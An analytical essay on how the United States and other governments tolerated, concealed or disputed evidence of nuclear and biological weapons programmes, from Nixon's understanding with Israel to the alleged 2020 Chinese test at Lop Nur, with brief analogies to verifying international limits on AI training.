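In April Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a study of the problem, known as NSSM 40. Even its title was secret for decades. He suggested that the study consider three situations, which differed partly in who knew about Israel's progress: (1) the current state of affairs, (2) the United States knew that Israel had completed a device but the Arab states did not, and (3) both the United States and the Arab states knew that Israel was ready to deploy nuclear weapons.

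The resulting paper, which the government declassified in the same file as Richardson (1969), *Israel's Nuclear Program*, set out a disagreement between the State and Defense Departments. Both wanted Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to make nuclear weapons. Defense proposed threatening Israel's supply of conventional arms, and put the chance of getting the promises without a public quarrel at about 75 percent. It reasoned that the Israeli military would not want to give up a reliable supply of American arms for nuclear missiles. State feared that the threat would push Israel towards nuclear weapons and use up influence that the United States might need for a peace settlement with the Arabs.

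Laird's deputy, David Packard, gave the bluntest warning. He wrote on 14 July that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" that left matters dangerous to American security in Israeli hands. But at a meeting on 26 June he had suggested that if Israel signed the treaty and promised not to deploy weapons, "we could live with a secret research and development program". The officials were arguing about how much hidden work to accept and how hard to push for a limit, and none of them expected Israel to give everything up.

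Kissinger worried instead that much of the harm would come from other countries' reactions, as his remark that public knowledge was almost as dangerous as possession implied. An open Israeli bomb might lead the Soviet Union to offer the Arabs a nuclear guarantee, strengthen the Soviet hold on them and raise the danger of American involvement. Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, reasoned that the international effects were "not triggered until it becomes public knowledge". The United States could not control what Israel built and might not want to try, but it might still persuade Israel to keep quiet.

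The same memorandum contains two good arguments against this policy. First, the United States would become an accomplice, because it would deliver the jets despite knowing what Israel had, while telling the rest of the world that it opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. Second, Israel could let the world know "indirectly but unmistakably" what it had without breaking its promise.

The second argument proved right, though with less harm than Kissinger might have expected. In December 2006 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, named Israel in a list of nuclear-armed countries on German television, Fox News reported. His aides insisted that he had meant a list of responsible nations. The slip changed nothing, as most of the world already took the arsenal for granted and both governments still declined to confirm it.

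Kissinger also saw that punishing Israel would defeat his purpose, because a sanction needs a stated reason and this one would reveal what he wanted to keep quiet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*, withholding the Phantoms would cause "enormous political pressure" at home and force the White House to disclose its belief that Israel was building a bomb. The Nixon Foundation says the administration would have had to release the aircraft or explain in public why it was keeping them.

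In their report to Kissinger, the officials who worked on the problem recommended studying whether to ask Israel only not to publicise a finished bomb, since publicity might be all that the United States could prevent. They added that, for the record, "we may not want to state our objective this way, not even to ourselves."

### Moscow's reasons for keeping quiet

American tolerance of Israel's bomb would not have worked if the Soviet Union had exposed it. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, believed that Moscow must know the general state of Israel's nuclear programme but might not want it publicly known. If it were, the Arabs would probably demand help to match it. The Soviets might not want to provide that help, so Nixon's advisers thought Moscow could "have an incentive not to know".

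The evidence for this was thin. The State and Defense paper noted that the Soviets had never raised the matter with Washington, which could mean that they saw it as America's problem or that they had not decided what to do. But the paper's forecast of the Soviet response to an Israeli arsenal suggests why they might have preferred silence. The paper predicted that Moscow would have to do something to keep its standing with the Arabs, and would probably announce that some of its missiles were aimed at Israel, promise the Arabs general support and sell them better conventional arms on easier terms. It described a Soviet transfer of nuclear weapons to the Arabs as extremely unlikely.

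The paper says that Arab governments also knew Israel's nuclear capability was well advanced, but it predicts that an actual arsenal would have a "profound" political and psychological effect on them. It predicts that they would probably leave the NPT and announce their own weapons programmes, although they would need at least ten years to produce a bomb even with major outside help. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had said that he would attack if Israel went nuclear. If Israel had acknowledged a bomb, he would have faced public pressure to carry out that threat, so Arab leaders may have had their own reasons not to insist on the truth.

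Several governments therefore knew or suspected much the same thing, but it did not become common knowledge. That was enough for Kissinger, who needed the Soviets and the Arabs to be free to act as if they had not noticed, even if they were not deceived.

### Nixon, Meir and the promise of silence

By mid-July 1969 Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantoms to put pressure on Israel. Historians were long unsure whether he had seen Kissinger's memorandum of 19 July, but the State Department's *The Rogers Plan*, an official list of the documents, records that Kissinger sent it for action and Nixon approved it. On 29 July Packard and Elliot Richardson, the acting secretary of state, put three requests to Rabin. They spoke of a "direct threat to United States national security" but could not back the requests with any threat of their own. Rabin answered in October.

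| What Richardson asked for | What Rabin replied |
|---|---|
| An assurance that not introducing nuclear weapons meant not possessing them | Introduction meant changing from a non-nuclear-weapon country into a nuclear-weapon country |
| An assurance that Israel would not produce or deploy the Jericho missile | No operational deployment for at least three years |
| The result of Israel's study of the NPT | The next government would continue to study it |

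Rabin had also told Kissinger that Israel would "not become a nuclear power". When Kissinger asked how a country could become one without possessing nuclear weapons, Rabin said only that his government preferred its own wording.

Between the request and the reply, on 26 September, Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone in the Oval Office. He later said he had dictated a record of the meeting, but nobody has found it, so historians have to infer what the two agreed from later events. The best evidence is a later note in which Kissinger wrote that Nixon had asked Israel to "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons or undertake a nuclear test program". This was almost exactly the definition that Rabin had given Warnke a year earlier. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably admitted to Nixon that Israel had the capability, but they call this informed speculation.

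Kissinger tried hard to find some value in Rabin's answer. He pointed out that it resembled the NPT's distinction between states with and without nuclear weapons, and that it would give the administration "a rationale for standing down". In February 1970 Rabin told him that Israel did not intend to sign the treaty, and Kissinger was noncommittal.

The White House then let the visits to Dimona lapse without telling the officials who handled them, and in June 1970 one of them was still trying to arrange a visit. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), a collection of the declassified papers, records similar discretion in 1975, when a congressman asked what the State Department knew about Israel's programme. The CIA was willing to say that Israel had produced nuclear weapons, but State Department officials wanted a vaguer answer, partly because a clear one, if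 it leaked, "would have the effect of fact".

Tolerating Israel's bomb thus meant misleading people both inside and outside the American government. Nixon had also given up the Phantoms, his best means of pressure, in exchange for a promise that Israel would continue the restraint it had practised since 1966. It is hard to tell how much the promise changed. It may have made the restraint firmer, since Israel avoided any public display of its nuclear capability even when it was in serious danger during the 1973 war.

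### The test site in the Kalahari

South Africa came much closer to a visible test. In early August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that one of its satellites had photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear explosion in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence examined the site and reached the same conclusion. Moscow also alerted Britain, France and West Germany, then published its accusation through TASS, the Soviet news agency.

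This was the opposite of the Soviet Union's silence about Dimona. The Soviet Union supported the movements fighting white rule in southern Africa, and it could embarrass Western governments by linking them to an apartheid state with a bomb. It did not have to worry that its allies there would demand nuclear weapons in response.

The Western governments pressed South Africa not to test. France, which was building the country's first nuclear power station, warned of serious consequences. On 23 August President Carter announced that South Africa had assured him that it had no nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop any, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that it would not carry out a test. That October the prime minister, John Vorster, said on American television that he was not aware of having made Carter any promise, but his engineers did abandon the site.

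Foreign governments learned the rest only 16 years later, on 24 March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six of a planned seven nuclear bombs and had dismantled them before it joined the NPT in July 1991. The government had decided in 1974 to develop what he called a limited deterrent. De Klerk said that South Africa had never carried out a nuclear test.

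If de Klerk was right about that, South Africa broke only one of its two promises, the one that outsiders could not check. The discovery in 1977 came early enough to stop a test, but it did not stop South Africa from building bombs. The country did not yet have enough enriched uranium for a weapon, and people who had worked on the programme later said that the Kalahari trial would have used a dummy core. South Africa could build the bombs without that trial. Its design fired one piece of uranium into another, as in the Hiroshima bomb, which the United States had dropped without testing the design first.

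De Klerk also said that if South Africa's military position became desperate, the government had planned to privately tell one or more major powers, such as the United States, that it had the weapons, in the hope of persuading those powers to intervene. South Africa therefore expected its bomb to be useful even if only a few foreign leaders ever heard of it.

### Pakistan and the yearly certificate

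The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred American aid to countries outside the NPT that began enriching uranium for weapons. In 1979 the Carter administration used it to suspend aid to Pakistan after discovering the country's enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American help to the Afghan guerrillas.

According to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), the Reagan administration obtained a five-year waiver of the Symington Amendment from Congress in 1981. One of Congress's conditions was that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon. Pakistan had lost its aid in 1979 for enriching uranium, but under the waiver it could keep enriching and still receive aid.

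American officials had plenty of information about Pakistan's program. In 1982 the envoy Vernon Walters told Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistani attempts to have bomb components made abroad. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Zia first conceded that the information "must be true" and then denied everything. Walters concluded that Zia was either badly informed or a "superb and patriotic liar".

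The Pressler Amendment, which Reagan signed in August 1985, asked for a more formal judgement. Each year, before aid could go to Pakistan, the president had to certify in writing to the leaders of Congress that:

- Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device;
- the American aid programme would significantly reduce the risk that it would come to possess one.

Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* describes these as a factual certification and a judgemental one, and argues that the amendment, read carefully, favoured continued aid. The history of the text supports this reading. Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn had proposed a version that would also have required the president to certify that Pakistan was not developing a device, which no president could honestly have done. The word "possess" was less strict, because a country that kept all the parts of a bomb in separate rooms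 could be said not to possess one. Warnke had rejected that argument in Israel's case.

On paper, the law put the burden of proof on Pakistan's defenders, because aid would stop automatically unless the president certified that Pakistan had no bomb. In practice, the president only had to sign. Reagan (1986), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, made the required certification in a single sentence and gave no evidence for it. A week later a newspaper report, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, described intelligence, which the administration considered reliable, that Pakistan had recently made dramatic progress towards a weapon. An official replied that nobody should take the certification as approval of the programme.

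The administration's priorities became plain in July 1987, when American customs officers arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium and a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges. Another law, the Solarz Amendment, required the United States to cut off aid to any recipient government that illegally tried, itself or through agents, to obtain material in the United States for a nuclear weapon. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, wanted Reagan to apply the law but suspected that the State Department's lawyers would find a way to avoid it.

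The lawyers asked whether the president could wait for the criminal trial to end. Stephen Solarz, the congressman who had written the law, answered that Congress meant the president to act on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a violation was more likely than not. The two sides largely agreed about what Pakistan was doing. They disagreed about how sure the president had to be, and a higher standard of proof would allow the aid to continue.

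Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, flew to Islamabad in August. Zia had promised Reagan that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, far below the level needed for a bomb. Armacost told him that American information showed enrichment above 90 percent at Kahuta. Zia laughed this off and said that the United States "will have to accept my word". Meanwhile, the State Department was telling Congress that a hasty reaction could weaken Reagan's position in talks with the Soviets over Afghanistan. A court later convicted Pervez, but Reagan continued the aid on grounds of national security.

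Representative James Leach thought the severity of the Solarz Amendment was part of the problem. He argued that it put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". He preferred a partial cut in aid, which a president might have imposed.

That November Secretary of State George Shultz recommended that Washington "now certify" that Pakistan had no bomb, according to Adelman (1987), in *Memorandum from Kenneth Adelman for the President, 'Certification on Pakistan'*. After Reagan left office, Bush (1989) continued the certifications in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, using the same wording as Reagan had three years before. American officials later acknowledged that when Bush signed, they knew Pakistan had probably exceeded some of the limits that earlier administrations had set.

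In October 1990 Bush did not sign the certificate, and most American aid to Pakistan stopped, although Pakistan had not tested a bomb. Washington needed Pakistan less after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Bush signed the 1989 certificate eight months after they left. By 1990 Pakistan had also reportedly gone further and shaped weapons-grade uranium into bomb cores, which made the certificate's words "does not possess" much harder to defend. Bush most likely withheld his signature because the evidence against Pakistan had grown stronger at a time when Washington had less reason to disregard it.

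The ban seriously affected Pakistan, among other things leaving 28 F-16 fighters undelivered, but it did not make Pakistan give up its nuclear weapons. In a 1995 Senate debate recorded by GovInfo, a critic of the amendment said that it had not worked and had penalised only one side in a regional arms race. Congress exempted most economic aid from the ban that year, according to the Arms Control Association.

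A sanction that depends on a finding can begin earlier than one that depends on a test, but a government that doesn't want to impose it can simply make the finding it needs to avoid doing so. The certificates to Congress recorded what the president was willing to state about Pakistan, and at least the last one differed noticeably from what his officials believed.

### Was there a bargain?

In *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* (2014), the historian Or Rabinowitz offers one explanation for all three cases. She argues that the Nixon-Meir understanding was the first of three Cold War deals, followed by deals with Pakistan and South Africa. Reviewing the book, Rajiv (2015) summarises the terms as Washington turning a "blind eye" to its friends' programmes as long as they did not test.

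Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, find that the United States first tried to stop each of the three programmes and, when that failed, continued to pursue more limited goals. It tried to keep its friends from testing or declaring their weapons, turning a capability into usable weapons, or passing nuclear material to other states. On this view the deals were a second-best form of non-proliferation policy rather than a sign that Washington had never much cared about its friends' bombs.

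The two works are compatible, since they mostly describe successive stages of the same policy, but they match some cases better than others. Pakistan follows the sequence closely. Washington cut off aid in 1979, restored it two years later and made its tolerance conditional on Pakistan not testing. But the bargain covered only what Washington could not overlook. Pakistan kept its aid after breaking its promise on enrichment, then lost the aid in 1990 even though it had not tested. A simple trade of tolerance for no testing does not explain this.

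"Failed" may be the wrong word for the case of Israel. Kennedy and Johnson tried to restrain the programme. Nixon had more leverage than either, because the Phantoms had not yet been delivered, but he chose not to use it. Within weeks of his taking office, his administration had also forbidden officials to plan any pressure on other countries to join the NPT. Kissinger had told two colleagues that any country with a serious security problem would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. By September 1969 it may have been too late to stop Israel, as the State Department's briefing suggested, but Nixon seems to have held back at least partly by preference. Rabinowitz and Miller's account is more convincing for the Kennedy and Johnson years than for 1969.

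South Africa is the weakest case for a bargain, at least in 1977. Carter openly obtained its promise not to test, under threat of consequences and after a Soviet accusation he could not ignore. He did not offer to overlook a bomb in return. South Africa got something like tolerance anyway, because once the test site was empty nobody could show what else the country was building. The UN imposed a mandatory arms embargo on it in November 1977, chiefly because of apartheid and its attacks on neighbouring states.

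It is also unclear how much the United States gained from these deals. Israel had chosen not to test before Nixon asked, and South Africa's bomb did not need a test. Pakistan had stronger reasons to test but held back through the 1980s, while it was receiving American aid. By 1998 Washington had already cut most of that aid over Pakistan's possession of a bomb, so it had less to withhold when it wanted to prevent a test.

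### What made tolerance possible

Several governments could know about a weapons program and still tolerate it, as long as nobody had acknowledged it in a way that obliged others to react. A test would have forced a reaction at once, and an announcement, a leak or a sanction with an honest explanation might have done the same. American policy toward Pakistan depended on silence, but the Pressler Amendment required the president to make a public certification about its program every year, and each one gave Congress and the press a new occasion to ask what he knew. Israel was much easier to tolerate because no law required such a certification. An AI model would be harder to tolerate quietly if its owner wanted to sell access to it.

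Alignment with the United States also mattered, because it gave Washington both a reason to tolerate a nuclear programme and leverage to stop it. Writing for the Wilson Center, Rabinowitz argues that common interests made the deals possible with all three countries and that their absence made North Korea different. Yet Rabinowitz and Miller also point to research on Taiwan, South Korea and West Germany, friends that the United States went to great lengths to keep from getting the bomb. A friend that depends on American protection has more to lose by refusing American demands. Washington's choice seems to have depended on what else it wanted at the time, how far the programme had gone and the domestic political consequences of applying pressure.

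Rivals had to cooperate as well, without any agreement. The Soviet Union stayed quiet about Dimona, since exposing it would have brought expensive demands from its Arab allies. It had nothing to lose by exposing the Kalahari site, and did so. Washington controlled neither decision. India's position was closer to the Soviet one over Dimona, if Rizvi is right that India and Pakistan had each recognised the other's capability before 1998. As long as neither tested, both governments could accept this without having to prove anything to their voters.

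## Disputed signals: the 1979 flash, the Sverdlovsk outbreak and the 2020 event at Lop Nur

With Israel and Pakistan, American officials chose how much of what they knew to admit. In other cases they had a signal but could not agree on its cause. Diplomats had faced this problem in the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to settle doubtful seismic events and Washington asked for seven.

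### Three inspections or seven

Both numbers had changed considerably by then. The American number started at 20 a year. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace that figure to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. Officials later treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union offered three in August 1960 and none in November 1961, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. After the Cuban missile crisis, it again offered two or three. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official American history, calls that last offer "a political concession", since Moscow still maintained that no inspections were necessary.

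A misunderstanding made the final haggling over inspections worse. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, twice spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets apparently thought the United States would accept two to four inspections, and on 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept that number. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

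Seismologists could estimate how many events they would fail to identify, but not how many of those an inspector had to visit. That depended on what risk of exposure would deter a Soviet leader and on how much hidden testing the United States could tolerate. Daley calls both figures, three inspections and seven, political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that by asking for only seven, Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed few inspections.

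Even a Soviet government with no intention of cheating had a motive to refuse inspections. President Eisenhower had liked them partly because they would open Soviet society to outside observers, and Khrushchev disliked them for much the same reason. He wrote in his memoirs that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, uses this history to argue that judging compliance is a political problem in its own right. Most writers had treated disputes over verification as a by-product of other disagreements. In Gallagher's account, governments agree on how to check a treaty when the important players at home and abroad want the treaty and believe that workable checks will not demand too much of them. They fail to agree for two reasons. Having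 each side police the other creates temptations to cheat and to spy, and opponents of the treaty can exaggerate the real technical difficulties until no system looks good enough.

This is why "adequate" verification has no technical definition. Instruments limit what anyone can detect, and somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Daley, summarising Gallagher's work, gives the example of decoupling, a real technique for weakening a device's seismic signal by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a full test ban assumed that an evader would find the right geology and make no mistakes, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the operation and the consequences of being caught. Science alone could not settle which assumptions a government should plan on.

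The best evidence for Gallagher's view is the Reagan administration's announcement that a comprehensive test ban was not an American priority even if monitors could verify it satisfactorily. By then, verification had been the stated obstacle for a quarter of a century. The events of 1963 also support this view. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued that the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubts about verification, but they also believed that America needed to keep testing to stay ahead in weapons technology, and a better seismograph would not have met that objection. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, and the negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

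Daley expects a similar contest over any compute threshold for AI. Governments would have to decide how large a secret training run must be before monitors are required to detect it, and with what probability and how quickly they must do so. Opponents of an agreement could present every imaginable way of evading it as proof that nobody could verify compliance.

The test-ban years also show how a government responded to suspicion that a rival had cheated. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had observed a joint moratorium on tests since 1958. By the summer of 1961 some American officials feared that Moscow was already testing in secret, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to resume testing in any case. Kennedy did not resume on suspicion alone, but he acted within a week once the Soviet Union openly abandoned the moratorium. It announced on 30 August that it was resuming tests, and on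 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, he ordered American underground tests. He did not begin testing in the atmosphere until the following April, partly because the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, saw no need to answer in kind.

### Leaks that both sides kept quiet

The 1963 treaty also produced doubtful cases. It forbade any underground test that spread radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders, and underground tests sometimes leaked. After a Soviet test on 15 January 1965, the US Air Force collected debris in the Far East. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who six days later in effect denied that any debris had crossed the border. Moscow also thought the treaty covered only particles, while Washington thought it covered gases as well.

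American tests leaked too. In December 1970 the Baneberry test sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air over Nevada, and Canada detected some of the particles. By early 1967 the Soviet government had asked Washington to stop raising such incidents, arguing that others could exploit them to undermine the treaty. A State Department document in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents".

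Each government had physical evidence of a possible breach by a rival it deeply distrusted, and each tolerated it. They could do so because both were open to the same accusation and wanted to keep testing underground, and neither thought the leaks gave the other a military advantage worth a public quarrel. Those reasons would make a much weaker case for overlooking a secret training run that produced a stronger AI model.

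### A double flash over the southern ocean

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash of light. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect nuclear tests, and a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere normally produces a double flash. The satellite could place the flash only within a 3,000-mile area that included the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the tip of Africa (National Security Archive, 2006). President Carter wrote in his diary that day that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing."

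Most of the experts who first saw the data thought the 1979 flash was a nuclear test. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports that a panel of scientists convened by the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, put the odds at two to one in favour of a test. The CIA put the probability at "90% plus".

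They then looked for confirmation. Air Force planes found no fallout, seismic records showed nothing useful, and the National Security Agency found nothing in its intercepted communications. Scientists in New Zealand reported traces of fallout in rainwater, but this turned out to be a false alarm. John Deutch, who was undersecretary of energy at the time, calls the Air Force's delay of several days at the start of the search "chillingly bad" in Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, a report on a 2019 meeting of officials who had worked on the case. The sensor was also in doubt, because the flash had some untypical features and the satellite was more than two years past its design life.

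In late October, as the story leaked, Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed eight outside scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT. Press limited them to technical questions, chiefly whether the signal could have had a natural cause or been a false alarm. By January 1980 they had concluded that they could not tell whether the light came from a nuclear explosion. In their final report they went a little further and judged that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear event". They thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite, or that something nearby had reflected sunlight into its sensors. Garwin, who had offered two-to-one odds on a test, signed the report. Another member, Wolfgang Panofsky, later called it a "scotch verdict", meaning that nobody had proved a test.

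Many people inside the government rejected this conclusion. The Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sound recordings and placed the source near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the recordings contained signals "unique to nuclear shots in a maritime environment" and called the panel's report a political whitewash. Stansfield Turner, who headed the CIA, said years later that he had never taken the panel seriously. Carter seems not to have believed the panel either. On 27 February 1980 he wrote of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a device at sea. But Deutch, who had access to the secret evidence, concluded that no test had happened and still thought so in 2019.

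Burr and Cohen believe it was a test, most likely Israeli, possibly with South African help. They cite later technical work at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, which suggests the satellite's sensors were working correctly. They also cite growing knowledge of the links between Israel and South Africa. South Africa probably could not have carried out a test alone, since it had too little enriched uranium to spare. The case for a test looks stronger now than it did in 1980, but it still depends heavily on the Navy's acoustic study, which the government had not released when Burr and Cohen were writing. The links between the two countries are circumstantial evidence.

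### What a confirmed test would have required

Confirming a test would have created serious trouble for Carter. An Israeli test in the atmosphere would have broken the 1963 treaty. Burr and Cohen say that sanctions for this and for violating American non-proliferation law would have been a "political catastrophe". Carter had brokered the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt only six months earlier. Washington would also have had to acknowledge the Israeli programme, which it had avoided mentioning since 1969.

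A senior State Department official reportedly warned Leonard Weiss, who worked for Senator Glenn, that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the 1979 flash a test. Glenn's 1977 amendment on nuclear sanctions would have been much harder to apply here than in 1998, because nobody had claimed this explosion, if there was one. Even proof that it was nuclear would not have shown who was responsible. An interagency study that December, summarised by the Wilson Center, assumed a detonation and considered South Africa, Israel, India, Pakistan and a joint operation, as well as a suggestion of a covert Soviet test.

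Participants still argue about whether politics shaped the Ruina report. Richard Muller, the panel's youngest member, told the 2019 meeting that anyone who knew the scientists would find the idea "laughable". Another participant, Jerry Mullins, recalled asking Ruina in 1985 why the panel had not listed the possible causes with probabilities that added up to one. Ruina replied that his job had been to see if there was any explanation other than a nuclear explosion. Muller objected that the remark was flippant and did not represent the rest of the panel.

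John Despres, formerly the CIA's senior officer for proliferation, offered the most persuasive account. He said that the standard of proof for action "was much higher than the intelligence would support at the time". That high standard was politically and diplomatically convenient, so nobody needed to put pressure on the scientists. If he is right, the panel could honestly give Carter the answer that suited him, because Press had asked whether another explanation was possible, and one nearly always is when there is one sensor and no debris.

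The Vela case weakens the claim that a nuclear test, as a signal, leaves governments no choice about disclosure. That was true of large explosions on a state's own territory. The 1979 flash was small, far out at sea and visible mainly to US instruments, so Washington could decide for a month whether to disclose it and for years whether to call it a nuclear test.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, five months before the flash, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to fall ill with anthrax, and at least 66 died. The city had a military biological facility, and the Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germs as weapons.

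The convention had no inspectors and no monitoring network. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, links this to the earlier deadlock over nuclear tests. After Moscow refused the seven inspections, talks on checking chemical and biological weapons also floundered. These weapons needed inspections even more than underground tests did, because satellites could not observe what happened inside a laboratory.

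The United States publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980 and asked for an explanation. Soviet officials answered that people had eaten meat from infected animals. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and some American scientists found this explanation plausible throughout the 1980s. In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, acknowledged that the military had caused it. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier leaned towards the Soviet explanation, later mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the military site on 2 April 1979.

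The Sverdlovsk outbreak revealed very little of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet scientists at many institutes had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1975, and they never had to do anything comparable to a nuclear test. The one event that foreigners noticed was an accident that looked like a cattle disease. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments then protested privately to Moscow.

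Punishment was hardly possible in the meantime. A member of the convention could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States never restarted its own offensive programme, which President Nixon had ended in 1969. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were still making germ weapons. This false belief helped them to justify a very large violation.

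A secret AI project would resemble Sverdlovsk more than an underground nuclear test. AI chips, like fermenters, can be used for permitted or forbidden work, and in both cases the first public evidence of a violation may come from an accident or an insider.

### Two small events, twelve seconds apart

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China was preparing more, with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide its activity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns" about activity at Lop Nur, China's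 old test site in Xinjiang.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles away, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The CTBTO had said on 6 February that it detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. On 17 February its head, Robert Floyd, reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and said that the data could not establish their cause. Both were far smaller than a 500-ton explosion, which is roughly the smallest that the CTBTO's monitoring network can reliably detect.

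NORSAR's seismologists found a signal too. Its compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, were strong compared with its shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Explosions often produce that pattern because they push outwards in all directions. A small earthquake can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

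If it was an explosion, nobody outside China can say how large. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's work on test verification, told Brumfiel that the magnitude would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT. That figure assumes no decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences in which the strongest decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In rock the study expected a factor of 20 to 40. The arithmetic is simple:

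true yield = apparent yield × decoupling factor

An apparent yield of 20 tons could therefore mean an actual yield of 400 to 800 tons in rock, or up to 1,400 tons in salt. The site's geology is also disputed. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, say that its setting in a salt lake suits decoupling, whereas Liang says that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock. According to the Academy's study, an evader could not be sure how much decoupling a cavity would achieve, which would make it hard to plan a large test and stay hidden.

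The size affects how much China could have gained. According to the same study, explosions under 100 tons are useful for safety tests and for some simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a state can work on improving the implosion that sets off a bomb.

Rodgers and Bermudez, both at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched several public databases and found no seismic event there on the day in question. They consider this inconclusive because the site is large, China could have used another part of it, and a tunnel test might leave nothing visible from above. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, by former Pentagon official Mark Schneider (2026), cites a *New York Times*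 description of another 2020 image, which showed extensive digging at a main tunnel, though countries also dig tunnels for permitted experiments.

Governments also dispute what counts as a test. The United States holds that the treaty bans any self-sustaining chain reaction, and Liang says that all the negotiating parties understood it this way. Rodgers and Bermudez say that the treaty contains no agreed definition and that the line is technically hard to draw. They also raise the possibility, mostly ignored in the public argument, that China ran a safety experiment that accidentally produced a nuclear yield. A US safety test did so in December 1957, releasing the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT.

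The CTBT provides for short-notice site inspections to address such disputes, but they are unavailable until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and the United States and China are among those that have not ratified it, as Kimball (2025) explains in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. All 187 signatories must still respect the treaty's purpose, but neither the United States nor China can use the inspections that might show whether the other has done so.

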